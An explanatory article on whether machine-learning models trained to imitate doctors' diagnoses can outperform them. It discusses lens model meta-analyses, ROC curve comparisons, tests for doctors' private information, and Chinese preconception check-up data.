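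A clinic that doesn't record outcomes can compute only Rₛ, since the other three quantities in the equation all involve Y. A low Rₛ may mean that the doctors are careless, in which case a copy would help, or that they respond sensibly to information the cues leave out, in which case it would hurt. A high Rₛ doesn't identify a good doctor to copy either. Goldberg looked for a way to pick out the best judge without outcomes and found that consistency "bore no relationship to judgmental accuracy".

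### How large the gains have been

One could still argue that C is usually small enough to ignore. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the algebra with results from many studies and concluded that copying improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He therefore thought people could apply it "blindly" where outcomes are missing, which would mean the clinic doesn't need to check anything.

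Later reviews mostly agree that the model does better on average than the judge it copies. In the 11 comparisons counted by Armstrong (2001) in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, the model did better in eight, did worse in one and tied in two. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, covered 35 studies with 52 tasks, 532 experts and 578 novices. Their table reports the gain as the model's correlation with the correct answer minus the judge's.

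| Tasks | Number of tasks | Average gain from copying |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52 | 0.07 |
| Judged by novices | 20 | 0.12 |
| Judged by experts | 32 | 0.03 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 |
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 |

The models did better than the experts in 42 of the 52 tasks, but in medicine the gains and losses cancelled out. When nine nuclear medicine physicians judged the probability of coronary artery disease from patient profiles, models of them did better by 0.07. When 40 general practitioners decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, the models did worse by 0.05. The largest medical losses, between 0.14 and 0.19, came from a study in which ten clinicians and five students estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests.

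These figures may understate what copying can do. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, corrected the studies for measurement error and similar flaws, which increased the estimated gain. Using those corrected values, Kaufmann and Wittmann estimated a gain of 0.23 instead of 0.07, though from a smaller set of studies. The corrected figure is still an average across tasks, so it doesn't show whether a particular hospital's gain would be above or below it.

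Why do experts gain so little? Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered lens model statistics from 249 tasks that researchers had studied over about five decades. Their working paper, which used a slightly larger set, reports average values for experts and novices separately. Putting these averages into the lens model equation gives a rough comparison:

| | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | C | Judge's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
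|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The gains of 0.13 for novices and 0.02 for experts are close to the 0.12 and 0.03 Kaufmann and Wittmann found. About half of the difference between the two gains comes from C. Experts often have a reason for departing from their own rule, and the model leaves it out. The rest comes from the first term of the equation, where perfect consistency adds 0.14 for novices and 0.09 for experts. Experts also had harder tasks, with a lower Rₑ, so the table does not show that novices are better judges.

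Both reviews probably make the copy look better than it would on a ward. About four fifths of Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks were laboratory exercises, and they found some evidence that copying has a larger advantage in the laboratory than in field studies. In most of the studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann reviewed, the judges worked from written profiles, so they had nearly the same information as the model. A doctor who examines a patient has more information than the model, and C rises if she uses the extra information well.

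Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that even linear models with random weights were better than real judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. His explanation for why the models win is that adding up the cues consistently is enough, provided that each one counts in the right direction. The model need not capture anything subtle in the expert's rule. If he is right, a model that copies doctors can do well even when they misjudge how much each symptom matters, as long as they know which way it points. If they have the direction wrong, the copy will too. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a model built from several judges removes their individual quirks but keeps their common misconceptions.

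### Learning from many doctors at once

A modern decision-trained model differs from these regressions in two ways. First, it can learn rules that are not weighted sums, such as "a fever matters only if the patient has recently had surgery", so it loses less of the doctors' skill. With enough data, the doctors' departures from the model are useful only insofar as they reflect the doctors' private information. Second, it usually averages the decisions of many doctors.

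Suppose the model averages the doctors' diagnoses for a group of patients who have identical entries in X and the same outcome. If 70% of those diagnoses are right, the model learns a score on the correct side of 0.5, so with a cutoff of 0.5 it is right about every patient in the group. If 70% are wrong, it is wrong about every patient.

Suppose the 70% majority is right in groups that contain a share s of the patients and wrong in all other groups. The doctors' accuracy is then 0.7 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s), and the model's accuracy is s.

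| Share of patients in groups where most doctors are right | Doctors' accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 90% |
| 60% | 54% | 60% |
| 40% | 46% | 40% |

The model diagnoses better than the doctors when s is above one half and worse when s is below it. The records can be the same in all three rows, because every group shows a 70-to-30 split and nothing in them identifies the groups where the 70% are wrong.

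*Who Said What*, a 2018 paper by Guan and colleagues on learning from many experts, showed that a model can be far more accurate than the labels it learns from. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits after deliberately corrupting the training labels. With half of the labels corrupted, the network misclassified only about 2% of new digits, compared with about 1% after training on correct labels. With 80% corrupted, it still misclassified only about 8%. The network outperformed its training labels because the corruption was random, so the correct label remained the most common one for each kind of digit.

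Doctors' errors are harder for a model to overcome. *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (2023) tested the idea on children's chest X-rays, using 1,000 training images with artificial errors in 5% to 25% of the labels. These errors lowered an ordinary image classifier's AUC by up to 14 points. Adding a penalty for giving different answers to two flipped versions of the same image reduced the drop, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.84, compared with 0.65 to 0.79 without the penalty.

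The paper concludes that the improved model beat its individual readers in most cases. That is hard to accept for readers who make few mistakes, since someone who mislabels 5% of the images at random would have an AUC of about 0.95 on the same scale. The simulation also favoured the model. Its "biased" readers always erred in one direction but on randomly chosen images, so their mistakes did not depend on what an image looked like. To set the strength of the penalty, the researchers used correctly labelled images, which a clinic without outcomes would not have. They acknowledge that correcting a bias is "near impossible" if all readers share it, for example because the edges of a lesion are ambiguous.

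A student model can also beat its teacher if it starts out knowing more. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained the large language model GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model. GPT-4 consistently outperformed the weaker model, and with an adjusted training method it often came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It had already learned much from its original training text, so the weak labels mainly had to show it which task to perform. Goel and colleagues reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that such gains are larger when the student and teacher know different things. A diagnostic model trained only on one hospital's records and diagnoses has no other source of knowledge.

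### When the copy has the best possible ROC curve

The comparisons so far used correlations or a single cutoff. Feng and colleagues worked out when a decision-trained model is as good as possible at every cutoff. Let p(x) be the true risk of a patient with data x. No classifier that uses only these data can have an ROC curve above that of p(x), and an outcome-trained model that learns p(x) exactly reaches this curve.

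Now let the doctors know p(x) too, but let their cutoffs differ, some being quicker to diagnose than others. Call the cutoff that a patient happens to meet S. The doctor diagnoses the patient if p(x) is above S, so the share of patients with data x who receive a diagnosis is

q(x) = P(S < p(x)).

The decision-trained model learns this share. If S does not depend on the patient's data, q(x) never falls as p(x) rises. If the cutoffs also vary enough to separate every level of risk, q and p rank patients in the same order, even though their values differ. An ROC curve depends only on that order, so q and p have identical ROC curves, and the model has learned the best possible ranking of patients without any outcome data.

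A model trained to copy doctors can diagnose better than they do only because the doctors disagree. If they all used the same cutoff of 0.2, the model would learn a score of 1 for everybody above it and 0 for everybody below it. Feng and colleagues show that its curve would then shrink to a single point. The doctors' errors can be as useful as their disagreements. In one of the paper's examples, doctors are swayed by an impression unrelated to the illness. The model still has the best possible curve, because the irrelevant impressions average out.

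The result can fail, as in the following example. There are 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and the data include only each patient's age (young or old) and one test (positive or negative). Each patient sees one of three equally busy doctors. The table shows the share of each group that receives a diagnosis under four assumptions about the doctors.

| Patients | Number | Ill | True risk | Doctors correct | Doctors overrate age | Doctors have age backwards | Doctors correct, stricter cutoffs for the old |
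|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, negative test | 600 | 12 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Old, negative test | 250 | 25 | 0.10 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Young, positive test | 110 | 33 | 0.30 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Old, positive test | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **AUC of the copy against the outcomes** | | | | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the "Doctors correct" column, the three doctors know each group's true risk and use cutoffs of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. The share of patients they diagnose rises with the true risk, so the copy reaches the best possible AUC of 0.84. If all three had used a cutoff of 0.2, the copy's AUC would have been 0.77, because it would have given one score to both groups above the cutoff and another to both groups below it.

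The doctors who overrate age use the same cutoffs but believe that an old patient with a negative test is in more danger than a young one with a positive test. They are right that age and a positive test both raise the risk, but because they give age too much weight, the copy ranks these two groups in the wrong order and its AUC falls to 0.78. The copy is still far better than guessing, but weights matter more here than one might expect from Dawes's argument.

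The doctors who wrongly think illness is more common among the young produce a model that makes the same mistake. Feng and colleagues give a more extreme example with only one feature, whose sign the doctors have wrong. The model trained to copy them then ranks all the patients in reverse order and does worse than chance.

In the last column, the doctors know every risk exactly but use higher cutoffs for old patients (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) than for young ones (0.01, 0.05 and 0.2). Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors might do this in pre-pregnancy check-ups because a wrong warning could lead an older, healthy couple to give up their last chance of having a child. The copy cannot separate this reluctance to warn from the doctors' estimate of risk, so it underestimates old patients' risk, and its AUC is 0.69.

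The last two columns contain the same diagnoses, but the doctors in one are wrong about medicine, while those in the other know everything that X can reveal and also care about the consequences of a false alarm. A researcher who has only X and D would build the same model from either column and could not tell which kind of doctor made the diagnoses. She also could not distinguish either kind from the doctors in the "Doctors correct" column unless she already knew which groups were at higher risk.

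Feng and colleagues propose fitting p(x) to the outcomes and q(x) to the diagnoses, and then testing whether q always rises with p. If it does not, the cutoffs depended on the patients' features or the doctors misjudged the risks. This check requires outcomes. In the pre-pregnancy data, where outcomes were available, the copy predicted the births only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53.

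### The predicted judge

The best-known recent test of a model that copies experts comes from the courts. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may wait for trial at home, and is supposed to base this decision on the risk the defendant would pose if released. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied such bail decisions in New York City. Besides a model trained on outcomes, they trained one to predict the judges' decisions from the case files, and this "predicted judge" outperformed the real judges. They took this as a sign that whatever the judges responded to beyond the file, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own mood, added more noise than useful information. In terms of the lens model, C was too small to make up for the judges' inconsistency.

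Feng and colleagues accept that a copy can outperform the people it copies but question this reading. Judges differ in how strict they are, and pooling strict and lenient judges into one average makes them look worse than they are individually. The predicted judge avoids this effect because it applies a single cutoff to everybody, so part of its advantage may come from uniform strictness rather than a better assessment of who is dangerous. A court might still want that uniformity, but its judges could achieve it by agreeing on a common standard and continuing to make the assessments themselves.

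## What does it show when the doctors fall below the classifier's ROC curve?

If the clinic does record outcomes, a researcher can draw the classifier's true ROC curve and mark the doctors' point on the same plot. When the point lies below the curve, researchers usually conclude that the classifier diagnoses better than the doctors. Feng and colleagues list well-known papers that drew this conclusion about heart tracings, skin cancer and eye disease, but warn that doctors who judge risk just as well as the classifier can also fall below its curve.

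### Why ranking by true risk gives the highest curve

The four groups of patients from the example with three doctors show why no classifier can do better than to rank patients by their true risk. Here they are again, from the highest risk to the lowest:

| Patients | Ill | Healthy | Ill per healthy patient | TPR with this group and all above it called ill | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, positive test | 30 | 10 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.011 |
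| Young, positive test | 33 | 77 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.097 |
| Old, negative test | 25 | 225 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.347 |
| Young, negative test | 12 | 588 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |

Calling a group ill finds its ill patients but turns its healthy ones into false alarms. To find as many ill patients as possible for a given number of false alarms, a classifier should start with the group that has the most ill patients per healthy one and work down. That ratio is p / (1 − p), which rises with the risk p. Any other rule with the same number of false alarms replaces some patients higher in the table with patients lower down, and so finds fewer ill patients.

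Statisticians know this result from hypothesis testing as the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Let f₁(x) be the share of ill patients who have the data x, and f₀(x) the share of healthy patients who do. A rule that calls a patient ill whenever f₁(x) / f₀(x) exceeds some fixed number has the highest TPR of all rules with the same or a lower FPR. By Bayes' rule,

f₁(x) / f₀(x) = [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] × [(1 − π) / π],

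so a cutoff on this ratio amounts to a cutoff on p(x).

The ratio is also the slope of the curve. It is 27 in the first group, then 3.9, 1.0 and 0.18 in the next three. Because the slope only falls, the best possible curve is concave, which means a straight line between two of its points never passes above it. A classifier that has learned the risks imperfectly has a lower curve, which may not be concave.

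Now take a point below a classifier's curve. The clinic's doctors are at an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.80. The invented model reaches the same TPR at an FPR of 0.08, and with a slightly lower cutoff it reaches an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of about 0.81. Between these two points, the model misses no more ill patients than the doctors do and raises no more false alarms. As *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* points out, its expected cost is then lower whatever price one puts on the two errors, because the cost per patient is

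(1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm + π × (1 − TPR) × cost of a missed illness.

Compared with the doctors, cutoffs outside the stretch of the ROC curve above and to the left of the doctors' point make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, so the plot alone doesn't show which is better.

A clinic that let the model make all 1,000 decisions at one of the better cutoffs could therefore expect fewer errors. This result applies to the doctors' combined decisions and doesn't show whether any individual doctor judges risk less well than the model.

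### Averaging doctors with different cutoffs

Suppose two doctors rank patients exactly as the classifier does, and all three have the ROC curve TPR = √FPR. Each doctor sees 500 patients, 50 of them ill, but one doctor has a much lower threshold for diagnosis than the other.

| | Ill patients found | False alarms | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict doctor | 10 of 50 | 18 of 450 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
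| Lenient doctor | 40 of 50 | 288 of 450 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Both together | 50 of 100 | 306 of 900 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Classifier with the same FPR | 58 of 100 | 306 of 900 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

Both doctors are on the curve, but their pooled point is below it because it is the midpoint of the straight line between them, and such a line runs below a concave curve (Jensen's inequality). The gap grows as the doctors' cutoffs spread further apart. Cutoffs varied widely in the Chinese pre-pregnancy data, where some doctors rated almost everybody as high risk and others almost nobody.

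The classifier finds eight more ill patients only because it applies the same cutoff to everyone. On this curve, the strict doctor's cutoff is a risk of about 0.22 and the lenient doctor's is about 0.065, so the strict doctor clears a patient whose risk is 0.15 while the lenient one diagnoses a patient whose risk is 0.07. The strict cutoff is correct for a doctor who thinks a missed illness is 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and the lenient cutoff is correct for one who thinks it is 14.4 times as bad. By their own weighing of the two errors, both doctors would do worse with the classifier's cutoff than with their own.

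A hospital that weighs false positives against missed cases the same way for all its patients should still prefer the classifier's totals of these errors. But as with the bail judges, having the doctors use a common cutoff would bring the same improvement, so the gap is not evidence that the classifier has more information about the patients than the doctors do.

A pooled point above a concave ROC curve is more informative than one below it. Points on or below a concave curve cannot average to a point above it, so unless the result is due to chance, at least one doctor is above the curve.

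### One doctor with several cutoffs

A single doctor can fall below the curve for the same reason if her cutoff varies from patient to patient. The previous section described three doctors who knew every risk exactly but were more reluctant to diagnose old patients than young ones. The most lenient of them calls a young patient ill if the risk is above 0.01 and an old patient ill if it is above 0.2. She therefore diagnoses everybody except old patients with a negative test. Her TPR is 75 / 100 = 0.75 and her FPR is 675 / 900 = 0.75, the same as if she had picked three quarters of her patients at random. The best curve has a TPR of 0.95 at that FPR, even though she already knows everything that can be learned from X about these patients' risks.

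Feng and colleagues derive a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma for this case. If a doctor's cutoff depends only on a certain feature, she can still be on the best curve among patients with the same value of that feature. So the researcher should draw separate curves for the young and the old. This doctor diagnoses every young patient, which puts her at (1, 1), the end of every ROC curve. Among the old, she finds 30 of the 55 ill patients with 10 false alarms. No rule based on X can find more ill patients with that few false alarms, so she is on the curve for the old too.

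This remedy works only if the researcher knows which features moved the cutoff and the records contain them. A doctor might lower her cutoff for a patient who lives far from a hospital, and nobody writes that down. Splitting the data by every recorded feature doesn't help. Patients with identical entries in X get the same score from the classifier, so its ROC curve among them is the diagonal. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* avoids the problem by assuming that each doctor uses one cutoff for all her patients. Under that assumption, a doctor below the best curve must be judging risks worse than the algorithm, apart from chance.

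### Chance, and cutoffs chosen with hindsight

The classifier's curve and the doctor's point are both estimated from a limited number of patients. With 50 ill patients, a TPR of 0.8 has a standard error of almost 0.06. Even if the classifier's true curve runs exactly through the doctor's true point, so that neither is better, the measured curve will pass above the measured point on some sets of test patients and below it on others. A researcher who searches the curve for the cutoff with the greatest lead over the doctor will therefore often find a lead that is due to luck. The researcher should fix the cutoff on other patients, because the doctor also had to decide before anyone knew the outcomes.

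It is a subtler mistake to set the cutoff so that the classifier's FPR equals the doctor's measured FPR and then compare their TPRs. The measured FPR is higher than the doctor's true FPR about half the time, and in those cases the matched classifier raises more false alarms than she does. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* shows that a cutoff chosen this way therefore fails to beat the doctor on both rates about half the time, even when her true point is strictly below the curve and other cutoffs would beat her on both.

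### Confidence regions, summary curves and new readings

Plotting each doctor separately removes the pooling artefact but makes each point less certain. The standard error is √(TPR × (1 − TPR) / number of ill patients) for the TPR and √(FPR × (1 − FPR) / number of healthy patients) for the FPR. Together they give an elliptical confidence region around the point. For a doctor with 500 patients, 50 of them ill, and a measured FPR of 0.10 and TPR of 0.80, the 95% region runs from about 0.065 to 0.135 in FPR and from 0.66 to 0.94 in TPR.

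One procedure in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* judges a doctor worse than the algorithm only if a single stretch of the curve beats every point in her region. This requires the curve to pass above the corner that combines the region's lowest FPR with its highest TPR, here (0.065, 0.94). The invented model's TPR at an FPR of 0.065 is about 0.73, so the procedure does not replace this doctor, even though her measured point is below the curve. With the same measured rates, she would need to have seen roughly 70,000 patients for the procedure to replace her. The paper calls this approach conservative and prefers a Bayesian one that replaces more doctors.

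Researchers who combine many studies of one medical test use another remedy. Each study may have used a different cutoff and reported a single point, much as each doctor supplies a single point. The researchers fit a smooth "summary ROC curve" through the points instead of averaging them. Doing the same for doctors avoids averaging a strict doctor and a lenient one into a point below the curve.

The fitted curve depends on the shape the researcher assumes, though. *Empirical Likelihood Based Summary ROC Curve for Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic Studies* (2018) notes that a few points are almost never enough to recover an individual ROC curve without further assumptions. A simple method assumes that the points fall on a straight line once both rates are converted to log odds. Fitting that line to the strict and the lenient doctor gives a TPR of 0.62 at an FPR of 0.34, but the TPR on the curve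 they share is 0.58 there. The researcher would conclude that the doctors are better than a classifier that ranks patients exactly as they do.

Doctors differ in skill as well as in cutoffs, so a single ROC curve cannot describe them all. *Human Versus Machine* (2022), a review of how researchers compare models with people, criticizes the use of average human sensitivity and specificity, but also the assumption that ROC curves can approximate humans.

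The assumption is unnecessary if doctors state how confident they are. A radiologist who rates each scan from 0 to 100 has her own ROC curve, because the researcher can move a cutoff along her scale. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several doctors rate the same cases, and the analysis allows for chance in the choice of both doctors and cases. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues reviewed the design and reporting of such studies from 2005 to 2013. A clinic cannot apply this method to the yes-or-no decisions in its files. It would have to pay doctors to read the cases again, and doctors in a study usually see the scan without the patient.

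### When doctors know more than the classifier

All the effects so far make good doctors look bad, but private information works in the other direction. The Neyman-Pearson lemma covers only rules based on X, so a doctor who also uses what she saw and heard can be above even the best possible ROC curve for X.

Suppose that of the 250 old patients with a negative test, 50 arrive visibly short of breath, and 20 of these 50 are ill. The records don't mention breathlessness. A doctor who diagnoses these 50 patients, along with everyone who has a positive test, finds 83 of the 100 ill patients and wrongly diagnoses 117 healthy ones. Her TPR is 0.83 and her FPR is 0.13. At that FPR, the best curve based on X has a TPR of 0.66.

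The two kinds of effect can cancel out. If the same doctor is so worried about missing the illness in young patients that she also diagnoses it in every one who tests negative, her TPR rises to 0.95 and her FPR to 0.78. She is then slightly below the curve, which has a TPR of 0.96 at that FPR. The plot does not show that she can spot 20 ill patients whom the classifier cannot tell from 230 others, an ability the hospital would lose if it replaced her with the classifier.

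### Testing for private information

A researcher can look for private information more directly by comparing patients whom the classifier cannot tell apart. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a statistical test. If doctors' decisions contain no useful information beyond X, then among patients with identical entries in X, those decisions are unrelated to the outcomes. Swapping them between two such patients would therefore not make the decisions less accurate on average.

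The researcher pairs patients with identical data X, swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair with probability one half, and counts the errors again. She repeats this 1,000 times and checks how often the shuffled decisions produced no more errors than the real ones. If they almost never did, the doctors must have been responding to something outside X that is related to the outcome.

Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut, where doctors had to decide whether to hospitalise them. A bad outcome meant that the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days. X consisted of the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points system that guidelines recommend for deciding who can safely go home.

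| Who is hospitalised | Share hospitalised | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

The physicians' point is almost exactly on the curve of this nine-item score, but the swap test suggests that they contribute something beyond it. A swap changes the number of errors only if the physicians hospitalised just one patient of the pair and just one of the two had a bad outcome. Among 1,000 pairs with identical data, there were 44 such pairs, and the physicians had hospitalised the right patient in 42 of them. Guessing would have produced about 22. In the smallest run, with 100 pairs, they were right in five of six such pairs, which could easily be luck (p = 0.061).

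The result means that no algorithm restricted to these nine inputs can reproduce everything the physicians knew, though one with the full medical record might. For instance, the physicians could have been reacting to blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and sometimes appear in the record but are not part of the score.

Pooling strict and lenient doctors doesn't by itself make this test falsely detect private information, because a doctor's general strictness is unrelated to which of two patients with identical features will do badly. Pooling could cause a false detection if one hospital had both sicker patients and more lenient doctors. A negative result would not prove that doctors have no private information, because there may be too few informative pairs. With many features, hardly any two patients are identical, so the researcher has to pair similar patients instead, which makes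 the test less reliable.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, dealt with this last problem by replacing identical patients with groups in which no model of a chosen type can usefully predict the outcome. If the doctors' opinions still predict it within such a group, a formula based on those opinions predicts the outcome better there than every model of that type. Its squared error is lower than theirs by at least four times the square of the covariance between opinion and outcome, minus a small allowance for how well the groups were formed.

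If half the patients in a group are ill, and doctors diagnose illness in 60% of the ill patients and 40% of the healthy ones, the covariance between diagnosis and illness is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. Using the diagnoses to predict illness lowers the mean squared error from 0.25, the error from predicting 0.5 for everyone, to 0.24. In a chest X-ray task, the algorithms were better than the radiologists on average, but human judgment improved the predictions for nearly 30% of the patients.

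### When the decision changes the outcome

The swap test treats a doctor's decision as a prediction that doesn't affect the outcome. Hospital admission doesn't fit this assumption well, because patients have to be in hospital to get an urgent procedure, and such procedures counted as bad outcomes. Some of the 42 correct pairs may therefore reflect what happened after admission instead of what the physicians foresaw. Alur and colleagues note that a different specialist decided on the procedures and that the researchers could see readmissions, which reduces the problem, but they list the effect of decisions on outcomes as a limitation.

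Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, proved that in general the problem has no statistical solution. They studied advisers at an American university who decide which students to help, and call a decision "expertly targeted" if it helps, if the adviser based it on something the algorithm could not see, and if it helps because of that. Translated to medicine, suppose 1,000 patients have identical data. Doctors treat 500, of whom 400 recover, and leave 500 untreated, of whom 200 recover. At least three accounts fit these numbers:

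- The doctors noticed which patients would benefit. Without treatment, only 100 of those 500 would have recovered, and treatment would have done nothing for the others.
- The doctors chose at random, and the treatment raises anybody's chance of recovery from 40% to 80%.
- The doctors noticed which patients would recover anyway, and the treatment does nothing.

The swap test would detect a relationship in all three cases, but the doctors targeted the treatment expertly only in the first. Data on more patients would not help distinguish the cases, because all three produce the same records. Under a mild technical assumption, expert targeting requires a relationship between decision and outcome, so the test can still identify candidates for closer study. Schechtman and colleagues found such a relationship for five kinds of advice and then read the advisers' meeting notes, which mentioned money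 troubles and personal circumstances that were missing from the algorithm's data. The notes are better evidence than the test that the advisers used private information.

The proof has less force where a diagnosis cannot affect the recorded outcome. For example, a radiologist's reading of an old scan cannot change a biopsy result that is already on file.

### Knowledge that would not change the decision

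Even if doctors have private information, a hospital might gain nothing by asking them for it. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that a second opinion is useful only if it could move the patient's estimated risk across the cutoff.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 0.4. A doctor's opinion would raise the estimate to 0.7 in a quarter of such cases and lower it to 0.3 in the rest, which averages out to 0.4. If the cutoff is 0.5, the model alone clears all these patients. With the doctor's opinion, the quarter at 0.7 are diagnosed instead, which cuts their chance of a wrong diagnosis from 0.7 to 0.3. This prevents an average of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 errors per patient. If the cutoff is 0.2, the model already diagnoses all of them, so the doctor's opinion makes the risk estimates more accurate but doesn't change any diagnosis.

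Shah and colleagues tested this with a chest X-ray classifier and five radiologists, who each judged 500 images for five conditions, making 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. They treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct answer. On average, a radiologist's reading considerably improved the model's predictions. They then calculated the value of that reading at three cutoffs.

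| Cutoff | Implied costs | Correlation between better prediction and better decisions | Combinations in which the reading ever mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Both errors equally bad | 0.48 | 25 of 25 |
| 1/6 | Missed illness five times as bad | −0.05 | 25 of 25 |
| 5/6 | False alarm five times as bad | −0.11 | 7 of 25 |

The argument is mathematically correct, and Shah and colleagues had a computer check the proof. It is less clear how much it matters in medicine. The radiologists' knowledge became nearly worthless only when a false alarm was five times as bad as a missed illness, and in most diagnosis a missed illness is worse. With a cutoff of 1/6, which treats a missed illness as five times as bad as a false alarm, consulting the radiologists still improved decisions. The patients for whom they most improved the prediction were a poor match for those for whom they improved the decision,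 which is a reason to choose carefully which cases to send them.

### An experiment that changed what the doctors knew

Records show doctors using whatever information they happened to have, but an experiment can control which doctors get which information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Each radiologist read some cases with the X-ray alone, some with the patient's clinical history, some with the predictions of an AI program, and some with both. The program had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and did not use clinical histories. Some of the radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings.

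The radiologists reported probabilities, so each had their own ROC curve and differing cutoffs were not a problem. The program's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. But among patients to whom the program gave similar scores, the radiologists still gave higher probabilities to those who had the condition. An optimally weighted combination of the program's scores and the radiologists' probabilities reached an AUC of 0.88. The radiologists therefore had information that the program's scores did not capture, although most of them performed worse than the program.

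The clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the correct answers, a small but statistically significant gain. The program's predictions did not improve accuracy on average, even though the radiologists moved about 18% closer to them. The predictions improved accuracy when the program gave a condition a very low probability, but reduced accuracy when the probability was intermediate.

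Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the program's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. If the same shadow on an X-ray leads both the radiologist and the program to triple the odds of disease, the odds should only triple, but a radiologist who counts the shadow as two separate clues multiplies them by nine. Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be best to leave most cases either to the program alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

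This experiment had no outcome data and measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The results were similar under several other ways of combining expert opinions. The five radiologists had read the clinical histories along with the X-rays. A participant who got the same history would tend to agree with them more often, even where the history misled everybody, so the 4% may overstate the value of the history. This standard also puts the program at a disadvantage, because its results were scored against the opinions of people who had more information about the patients.

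## What did a dataset with both diagnoses and birth outcomes reveal?

Since 2010, China has offered free medical check-ups to couples who plan to have a child. The programme mainly serves rural areas, according to *The trend of caesarean birth rate changes in China*. Staff examine both partners, and a doctor rates the couple as normal or as high-risk because of the wife, the husband or both. *Nationwide-free preconception care strategy* describes how health workers later telephone to ask how the pregnancy ended. The records therefore contain both a doctor's decision and an outcome for the same couple, which the clinic in the earlier examples never had.

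Feng and colleagues first studied Henan province, using data on 192,551 couples and 1,526 doctors, with 282 features per couple. They counted any high-risk rating as a diagnosis of "risky". The doctors rated 20.2% of the couples as risky, and 2.2% of all couples had an adverse outcome. The rating matched the outcome for 78.58% of couples.

These three figures are enough to work out the doctors' point. Accuracy and the share rated risky add up to 2π × TPR + (1 − π), so

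TPR = (0.7858 + 0.202 − 0.978) / (2 × 0.022) = 0.22,

and the FPR is then 0.20. The doctors gave a risky rating to 22% of the couples whose pregnancy went badly and to 20% of the others.

### Three areas under the curve

Feng and colleagues trained two neural networks of the same design on 80% of the couples and tested them on the rest. One learned to predict the outcomes and the other the doctors' ratings.

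| Network trained on | Tested against | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' ratings | Doctors' ratings | 0.828 |
| Outcomes | Outcomes | 0.677 (± 0.012) |
| Doctors' ratings | Outcomes | 0.533 (± 0.024) |

The first row shows that the doctors responded to the recorded features fairly consistently. A researcher with just the ratings could have calculated only this row, and might have reported a model that reproduces expert judgment well.

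The last row compares the same network's scores with the birth outcomes, which they predict barely better than chance. The doctors responded consistently to patterns that had little to do with how the pregnancies ended. The records did contain some information that could predict the outcomes, since the network in the middle row, which was trained on outcomes, reached a modest AUC of 0.677 with the same features. The network trained to imitate the doctors hardly used that information.

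This result doesn't show that the doctors were incompetent. They may not have meant "risky" as a forecast of an adverse birth. Every couple also received medical advice based on the risk factors found, according to *China's community-based strategy of universal preconception care in rural areas*, so a "risky" rating may have helped to prevent an adverse birth. Feng and colleagues urge caution because the doctors may have used different cutoffs for different couples.

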